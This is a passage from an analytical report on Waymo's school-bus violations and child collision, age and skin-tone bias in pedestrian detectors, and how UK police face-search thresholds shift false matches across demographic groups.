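In this case the software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right query to a person, who answered it incorrectly. Changing the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented that error. Two days later, according to the Austin district, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The board announced its investigation on 23 January and has not yet determined a probable cause.

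Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, reviewed the Austin cases and concluded that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. He told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that patches should keep the fleet from repeating the same error. The January incident involved a new error, so it doesn't contradict him, but a child at a bus stop faces the same danger whichever error causes a car to pass the bus.

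On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its earlier inquiry with recall query RQ26006, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three quarters of the company's own fleet according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the total number of incidents is confidential. A recall query is not a finding of fault, although it can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

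NHTSA's statement that most violations came after the fix is hard to reconcile with the districts' figures, in which most violations up to January came before it. NHTSA must be counting incidents that those totals leave out, perhaps from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. Violations also didn't necessarily become more frequent after the fix, because the defective software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period since then could be almost a year.

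Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Its reply is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between November and March, or if police issued no citations for them. The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but citations depend on cameras and on somebody reviewing the footage, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

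### What a crash rate leaves out

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, so it very slightly lowers the crash rate. Even a collision that injured a child would have raised Waymo's injury crash rate by only about half of one per cent, because its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes in the 271.3 million miles in its June 2026 figures.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. Let $p$ be the probability that an illegal pass injures a child. The two districts had counted 32 passes by late January, and none of the reports about them mentions an injury. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce 32 harmless passes in a row at least 5% of the time is given by

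$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.09$$

The record therefore can't rule out an injury rate as high as one in every 11 passes. The true rate is probably much lower, but showing that from injury counts alone would take hundreds or thousands of passes.

Counting violations gives an earlier warning than counting injuries, because violations are much more common. Austin accounted for about 8% of the miles in Waymo's June figures. If its share was the same in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 160,000 miles a week there and had about 10 recorded school-bus violations per million miles. Their injury crash rate in Austin was 0.52 per million miles.

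This estimate is rough, and miles are a poor measure of exposure because most involve no stopped bus. A better rate would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars in Austin would fail once in 100 encounters if they met 150 stopped buses a week, but once in 1,000 if they met 1,500. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but no figure is public.

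Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires the same information about the drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no numbers. The company also claimed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*. That may be true. Although five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, that stop was chosen because a Waymo car was involved, and a single stop can't establish a rate for either group.

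Some violations are also more dangerous than others, though each counts the same. A car that creeps past an empty kerb creates less risk than one that drives off while a pupil is in the road. Waymo argues that its sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses.

### Austin's request to stop driving at school hours

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. The Atlanta district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during the hours Austin had listed, or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

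Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. When CBS News asked about the federal inquiry for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo cited its overall crash record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and did not comment on the district's request. The pedestrian figure is more relevant to the district's concern than the overall record, but it combines people of all ages on all kinds of street, so it doesn't show how safe children are at bus stops.

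Waymo could have made a better argument from the same record. Its June figures show 2.73 injury crashes avoided per million miles. At that rate, if its cars drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours in question, a halt would have led to about one extra injury crash every seven weeks, assuming human drivers covered the same distance. In seven weeks at the autumn rate, Waymo's cars would have passed about 11 buses illegally. Counting injuries alone, the halt would have been worthwhile only if about one in 11 of those passes injured a child, which is unlikely. The human drivers would also have passed some buses illegally.

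Two considerations favour the district. First, hitting a child on foot can cause far more harm than a typical injury crash, so a comparison that weighted injuries by severity would justify a halt at a much lower probability. Second, robotaxis made the roads safer for everyone in Austin, but the school-bus defect endangered pupils, who had no say in the matter. Waymo might have reduced that risk with less disruption by keeping its cars off bus routes at the scheduled times.

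### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. No school bus was involved. NHTSA's notice opening the inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says the child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked car during morning drop-off. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

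Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* quotes the company's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

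Waymo's comparison is about how well the car reacted once the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A human driver who had slowed to 10 mph on seeing the double-parked cars would have needed to brake less. Riggs said in Waymo's favour that its cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, which many people don't.

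NHTSA opened this inquiry on 28 January, and press reports in November 2026 mentioned no outcome. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply to the regulator, including the number of times its cars had driven through school zones. Without that number, nobody outside the company and the regulator can calculate how often its cars hit children there. If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the child in time to brake hard, but some pedestrian detectors don't work equally well for children and adults.

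## Pedestrian detection: children, skin tone and darkness

A car can brake for a pedestrian only after its software has detected them. Since 2019, several teams have tested whether camera-based detectors miss some people more often than others. They found that detectors miss children more often than adults. One team reported in 2023 that detectors were also much worse at finding dark-skinned people, but that result disappeared when the researchers revised their paper.

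### How a test decides that a detector found someone

A pedestrian detector takes an image and draws a rectangular box around each person it finds, along with a confidence score. To test it, researchers draw their own boxes around the people in the image and compare the two sets. The usual measure of agreement is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area of intersection}}{\text{area of union}}$$

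If the overlap is more than 50%, the person counts as found. The miss rate is the share of people whom the detector fails to find:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{people missed}}{\text{people found} + \text{people missed}}$$

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 60% and the person counts as found. If the pedestrian is half that size in the image and the detector's box is still 10 pixels off, the overlap is only 33% and the person counts as missed. Small figures are therefore more likely to count as missed, even when the detector has roughly located them.

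The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, which would make a car brake unnecessarily. To limit false alarms, engineers discard detections below a confidence threshold, and their choice of threshold greatly affects the miss rate. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested one small general-purpose detector in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. It missed 6% of people when they kept every detection and 62% when they kept only those scoring at least 0.75.

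### Children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street pictures taken in Europe and the United States. Four were general detectors that also find cars and traffic lights, and four specialised in pedestrians. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female, and a third settled disagreements. The team left out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. This produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels, and another 3,513 labels for skin tone came from an earlier study.

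On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Each detector missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The labellers could judge age only by appearance, but random errors in those judgments would make the measured gap smaller.

The averages combine good and bad detectors. The two best of the eight, the general detectors Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed about 5% of adults and 26–27% of children. The worst, a specialised detector called PRNet, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. The best two were about 5 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, and PRNet only 1.4 times as likely, but PRNet missed more than twice the share of children. An engineer who chose PRNet for its lower ratio would put more children at risk.

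In an earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 33 older detectors on pictures of 589 people, about 7% of them children. On average, the detectors missed children about 1.3 times as often as adults, and the 24 best all had a higher miss rate for children. The most accurate detector missed children at nearly twice the rate it missed adults, but it still found more children than the runner-up did.

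Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to children's smaller size. Children fill fewer pixels than adults, and detectors are known to have trouble with small objects. When the team plotted the sizes of all the bounding boxes, children's boxes tended to be small, as did those of people the detectors missed.

A 1.1-metre-tall child 20 metres from the camera looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. If detection depended only on height in the image, a car driving towards them would have to get 11 metres closer to the child than to the adult before detecting them, which takes about one second at 25 mph.

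The two plots suggest that size contributes to the gap, but they don't show how much. A better test would compare children with adults whose boxes are the same size, much as Pfohl and colleagues reweight patients by age. Brandão suggests two other causes. Children may be rare in the training images, and they run, bend down and sit more than adults do. Training on more images of children would help with both, but a child who is too small in the image may need a sharper camera or a different sensor.

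An overall miss rate would hardly reveal the age gap, because only 591 of the 20,115 labelled people were children:

$$0.0294 \times 43.89\% + 0.9706 \times 23.75\% = 24.34\%$$

Including children raises the overall miss rate only about 0.6 percentage points above the adults' rate. If the detectors missed 88% of children, twice the current share, the overall rate would rise by another 1.3 points. Cutting the adults' miss rate by one point would reduce the overall rate more than bringing the children's rate down to the adults' current level.

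### The skin-tone result that changed

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, from August 2023, reported that the detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave this figure alongside the one for children. In the release, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their cars have the same problem.

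In the later version, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. The 0.44-point gap is not statistically significant and goes in the other direction. In September 2025, the university's page still had the old figure and no correction. The revised paper's introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, just before it gives the new result.

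Both versions use the same eight detectors and compare miss rates on four image sets. Both also report dry-weather results separately, so readers can see where the change came from.

| Detector | First version: light-skinned missed | First version: dark-skinned missed | Later version: light-skinned missed | Later version: dark-skinned missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
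| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for almost all of the change. Their miss rate for dark-skinned people fell from about a third to under 4%, while the results for the other six barely changed. The paper doesn't explain why. The team may have used a weaker model the first time, but a weaker model should also have missed many more light-skinned people, and neither detector did. An error in running or scoring the two detectors seems more likely.

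The new average of 0.44 points also combines differences in opposite directions. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, while the specialised ones missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points. The study therefore provides little support for the claim that pedestrian detectors in general disadvantage either group, although a particular detector might.

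The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, whose result depended on how closely a detector's box had to match the labelled one. They used average precision, which rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false boxes. With a required overlap of 75%, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less precise boxes around darker-skinned people, which could matter if a car uses the box to work out exactly where someone is standing.

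Wilson and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the gap. The gap remained when they removed partly hidden people, and it was about the same size in daytime pictures alone. To test whether the weight that training gives each group explained it, they retrained a detector so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much as normal. Scores at 75% overlap improved for both groups, but a gap of about five points remained.

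Their main limitation was that the sample included only 100 darker-skinned people. They calculated that a detector's score for that group could be off by as much as 17 percentage points, and that confirming a true gap of five points would take pictures of about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. Li and colleagues had a larger sample, but it included only 789 people with dark skin, and they came from the same collection of images, so the two studies are not fully independent. However, both now find a gap of less than one point at 50% overlap.

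### Darkness

Detectors miss more adults and children in the dark. Li and colleagues found that the average miss rate for adults rose from 18.80% by day to 37.72% at night, while the rate for children rose from 41.25% to 63.20%. The gap between children and adults was three percentage points wider at night, but the ratio of the children's rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the labelled children appeared in night images, so the wider gap could easily be due to chance.

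The difference between men and women is better supported because the groups are larger. By day the detectors missed nearly equal shares of men (17.24%) and women (17.32%), but at night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women. All eight detectors did worse on women at night, and the difference was significant for six. The detectors also did worse on women in low-contrast images, but the study doesn't establish whether clothing, height or something else is responsible.

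Most of the decline at night came from the specialised detectors. Their average miss rate for adults rose from 29% to 63%, while that of the general detectors rose from 8% to 13%. The training pictures are probably one reason. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that the versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN they used had been trained on CityPersons, and all of the CityPersons images that Li and colleagues tested were taken in daylight. A developer who tested such a detector only in daylight would have little warning of how badly it performs after dark. Many of the night pictures come from a different collection than the day pictures, so the night figures only approximate the effect of darkness.

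The evidence on skin tone from night images is weak. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues concluded that darkness made detectors even worse for dark-skinned people. In the revised version, the detectors missed light-skinned people 3.16 percentage points more often at night, but the percentages imply that those images included only 119 dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues also found that detectors did better on darker-skinned people at night, from a sample of just 15. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson's study as finding lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, which is the opposite of its night-time result.

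### Posture, hidden legs and wheelchairs

Factors other than age and skin tone also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, almost ten times as many people as Li and colleagues had labelled by age. Khoshkdahan's team used software to work out each person's posture from marked points such as knees and elbows, rather than judging traits such as age or skin tone.

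At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people in a walking stance. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind (by 6.3 points) or from the front (by 3.0 points). A pedestrian crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it, so the higher miss rate for side views affects the people most likely to be in the car's path.

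The miss rate rose even more, by 21.1 points on average, when something blocked the view of a person's hip, knee or ankle. It rose by 12.2 points for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist, and by 4.7 for a hidden part of the face or head. Parked cars hide people from the legs up, and they hide more of a child than of an adult. This could add to children's risk in real traffic, but Li and colleagues could not measure that effect because they left out anyone who was largely hidden.

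Size can't explain everything. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference went in the same direction as before. With one large general-purpose detector, raising the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the gap between the two leg positions from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Further training on pedestrian pictures would have made another detector seem more even-handed to an engineer who checked only leg position. The training reduced the gaps for leg position and hidden joints, but it more than doubled the gap between side and back views, from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

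Wheelchair users already face more danger on the road. Kraemer and Benton estimated in 2015 that their pedestrian death rate in the United States was 36% higher than that of pedestrians in general. A seated adult is also about as tall as a child, so if detectors miss children because their bounding boxes are small, wheelchair users probably have the same disadvantage.

Developers have had few suitable images for testing whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often than other people. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) argues that most training sets include too few vulnerable pedestrians and introduces a new set of labelled images to help correct this. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), an established collection of more than 17,000 images of people with and without mobility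 aids shows only indoor scenes, such as hospitals. A detector trained on hospital corridors may not work on a dark street. Newer outdoor collections should help with training, but researchers would also need to label wheelchair users in ordinary driving images and compare how often detectors miss them with how often they miss other people.

### From single pictures to moving cars

A detector can miss a pedestrian in one picture without causing a collision, because a car's cameras take many pictures every second and its software tracks objects from one picture to the next. If misses were independent from picture to picture, a detector with the average miss rates from Li and colleagues would miss a child in five pictures in a row 1.6% of the time and an adult 0.08% of the time. The gap between children and adults would shrink from 20 percentage points for one picture to 1.5 for five, but the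 ratio would grow from less than 2 to more than 20.

Real misses are correlated, because a child who is hard to see in one picture, due to distance or a parked car, is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later. The true miss rates over five pictures must therefore be higher than in this calculation, and tests on single images aren't enough to work out the gap or the ratio.

Many self-driving cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar provides its own light, so it does not depend on street lamps. Brandão warned that the pattern of real accidents would probably differ from his results, because cars with these sensors have more than camera images to rely on and see the same person repeatedly as they approach. He added that lidar data can have their own biases. For example, a child is a smaller target than an adult for a laser as well as for a camera.

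Detecting a pedestrian is also only one step in avoiding a collision. The car in the Tempe crash had detected Elaine Herzberg, and Waymo says its car in Santa Monica had detected the child, so a lower miss rate would not by itself have prevented either collision.

Zhang's claim that commercial cars share the biases of research detectors is therefore a hypothesis. It is fairly plausible for age, because smaller people are harder for most sensors to detect and researchers have found the gap between adults and children in both old and new detectors. For skin tone, the claim rested partly on a result that the team has since revised.

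Operators could provide the best evidence, but Waymo doesn't publish its pedestrian results by age, and other robotaxi companies don't appear to either. Waymo's total of 7 pedestrian injury crashes, against about 93 for human drivers, is too small to show whether children benefit as much as adults. Suppose a tenth of the 93 crashes would have injured a child. If Waymo's cars protected children as well as everyone else, about 0.7 of their 7 crashes would have involved a child, or 1.4 if they were half as good at protecting children. A count of zero, one or two would fit either assumption. Waymo could learn more from cases where its cars detected a pedestrian late or braked hard, comparing children with adults at the same distance.

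### Automatic brakes in ordinary cars

Most pedestrians encounter far more ordinary cars than robotaxis. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. They usually have fewer sensors than a robotaxi, so weaknesses in camera-based detection may affect these systems more.

NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that can brake for pedestrians. Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* reports that the rule applies to vehicles under 10,000 pounds, that manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and that the systems must detect pedestrians by day and at night. The night requirement matters because a system that passed only daytime tests could have the same weakness as the specialised research detectors.

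NHTSA tests automatic emergency braking systems with standard adult and child dummies. In one test, an obstruction hides the dummy from the car before the dummy crosses the road. NHTSA corrected an error in that test in November 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Testing with a child dummy gives manufacturers a reason to make sure their cars brake for someone that small, which an average miss rate does not. But tests with standard dummies can't establish whether a system works equally well for people with different skin tones, and a standing dummy is a poor substitute for a wheelchair user.

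The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to reconsider rules that had not yet taken effect. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the case has been on hold since that February, when the court paused it at the Department of Transportation's request, and the 2029 deadline still applies. The department filed another status report on 23 March 2026. If the department weakened the night tests, people who walk after dark, including those whose shifts end late, would lose the most.

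Pedestrian automatic braking systems still have trouble at night. Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported on a study that advised drivers not to rely on automation alone to detect and avoid pedestrians.

Clothing that makes pedestrians more visible to drivers can make automatic brakes less likely to stop for them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, tested the automatic brakes of three cars at night with a dummy in different outfits. Two of the cars often failed to brake when the dummy wore reflective clothing, while the third avoided hitting it almost every time. The third car's results suggest manufacturers can solve the problem with existing technology. Until they do, the risk falls mainly on people who have taken precautions and on road workers whose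 employers require them to wear reflective strips.

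## Police face search in the United Kingdom: how one threshold shifts the errors

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face that resembles a suspect's. As with pedestrian detection, someone has to set a threshold, the score at which a result counts. A low threshold puts innocent people on a list of possible suspects. In 2024, police chiefs learned that this happened far more often to some groups than to others. They raised the threshold, then lowered it again a month later.

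### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software extracts features from the face and compares them with every photograph in the database, giving each comparison a similarity score. It then drops any photograph that scores below the threshold and lists the rest by score, up to a maximum number. A trained officer looks through the list.

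If the suspect's photograph is in the database, the software may fail to list it. If it isn't, anyone the software lists is a false match. The false-match rate covers only searches for people who are not in the database:

$$\text{false-match rate} = \frac{\text{searches that list at least one person}}{\text{all searches for people not in the database}}$$

A low threshold helps with blurred or old pictures, whose true matches score poorly, but it can produce more false matches for some groups than for others. If photos of two unrelated Black women tend to score higher against each other than photos of two unrelated white men, a threshold that excludes nearly all false matches between white men will still allow many between Black women.

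A false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, not the person in the probe image. The person harmed is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the results on 4 December 2025 in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, who were either agency actors and extras or police cadets under 18. Some pictures imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or were taken with a phone or an ordinary camera. The laboratory mixed pictures of the volunteers with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches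 for people in this test database and 3,914 for people who were not in it.

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at four thresholds, with false-match rates in every column after the second.

| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
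| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap in false match rates between Black and white women grows from 9.8 percentage points to 56.7, while the ratio falls from about 100 to about 5. Press reports used the larger ratio, which is very uncertain because the rate for white women at 0.80 corresponds to roughly one false match. The rate for Black women is also imprecise because the test included only 60, but even the low end of its margin of error is close to 5%.

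Reporting false-match rates by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of the variation. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for Black people combines a very high rate for women with a low one for men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

Errors were also unequal at a stricter threshold of 0.90. The software listed no strangers and found 91.9% of the people in the database, but it missed 17% of the Black men, compared with 9.5% of the white men.

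### Why the real rates may differ

The national database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike. If it behaved like 105 separate databases of the test's size, a false-match rate of 0.2% would become

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{105} \approx 19\%$$

This overstates the effect, because the database holds several pictures of some people and the scores within a search are related. But a threshold that looks safe in the test may still produce many false matches in use.

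The test database was also balanced, unlike the real one, almost certainly. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, which cover the same three ethnic groups, white men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the national database has a similar mix, a search for a Black woman could confuse her with relatively few other Black women, while a search for a white man could confuse him with millions of other white men. The gap between groups could therefore be smaller in real searches than in the table.

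The laboratory estimated part of this effect by reweighting the probe images to match the arrest figures, while keeping the database balanced. At a threshold of 0.70, White men then made up 29% of the strangers who came top of a list, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. Asian men account for only 7% of arrests. The laboratory found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of people on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

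### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office agreed contracts for the test in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025). According to documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. This was more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

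Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At the roughly 25,000 searches a month reported in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match a month.

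The fall was larger than the laboratory's figures would have led one to expect. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 in the test reduced the share of people found by only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the lost leads may have been false matches, in which case the forces were complaining mainly about the loss of incorrect leads. Alternatively, true matches may score much lower in real police work, where police often have only a blurred still, than in the test, where the pictures were sharp and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. If so, the higher threshold left real suspects unidentified.

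Both effects probably contributed, and they support different decisions. The figures of 56% and 14% count all potential matches, right or wrong, so they can't show how much each effect contributed. Police could have found out by checking how many of a sample of the lost leads identified the right person. The laboratory also says that the threshold may need adjusting to image quality, which suggests a compromise, with a high threshold for clear images and a lower one, plus more checks, for poor images.

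The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, quotes inspectors' figures that also suggest a low threshold. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

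The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, did not know about the reversal when it happened. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, says that it had learned of the bias only the week before and calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police and crime commissioners who speak on technology for their association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the system "without adequate safeguards".

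### How much human review helps

Police justify the lower threshold by pointing out that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks them again, and guidance requires other evidence before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to the council's documents.

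A few months later, in January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that the officers who interviewed Choudhury laughed at how little he resembled the man in the picture. Thames Valley Police later wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves. This is a poor defence of human review, since that comparison should have prevented the arrest.

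In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of matches. In the laboratory's test, the right person was first or second in every search but one, so when the picture is clear, the 32nd face is almost certainly a stranger. A poor picture might put the right person that far down the list, but an officer would need strong evidence from elsewhere. Reviewing the list is also hard because the software picks the strangers who look most like the suspect.

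Two cases are too few to show how often review fails. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes better evidence, a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photographs). Some made too few other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. These findings weaken the argument for a low threshold, which depends on careful checking.

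Face search has real benefits, though police usually report them as leads. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* reports that 410 searches in sexual-offence cases produced 131 intelligence matches. It also reports that face search helped find early leads after a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival, and that the suspects were later convicted. To compare these benefits with the harm, police would need to record how many matches were wrong and what happened to the people concerned. Critics such as the campaign group Big Brother Watch complain that officers don't always log their searches, so a person may never learn why they became a suspect.

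Police could reduce false matches without changing the threshold by deleting photographs they should no longer hold. They took Choudhury's picture in 2021 when, he says, they mistook him for a suspect after he was attacked on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph. A judge ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures was unlawful, yet the inspectors still found forces holding images they should have deleted. Past arrests therefore determine who can be falsely matched later. Black people account for nearly 10% of arrests in the laboratory's figures but make up 4% of the population of England and Wales.

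### Live cameras and the people they scan

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes the same laboratory's tests of it for two police forces. The tests found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts than white or Asian people. The live system used a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, so its 0.6 doesn't correspond to 0.6 in the table above.

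The Metropolitan Police cited the study as evidence that its system was free of bias. Pete Fussey, a researcher who had independently reviewed the force's earlier trials, replied that there was too little data to support that claim. A strict threshold causes so few false alerts that a test can easily miss a difference between groups. The same caution applies to the 0.85 row of the table, where Black women still have the highest rate, although the differences are not statistically significant.

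False alerts are a small share of the total in operation. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the force made 962 arrests. Ten errors are too few to compare groups reliably, but they can still be serious for the people involved. Officers in London stopped and questioned Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime activist, for more than 20 minutes after a false alert, and he has challenged the force in the High Court. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

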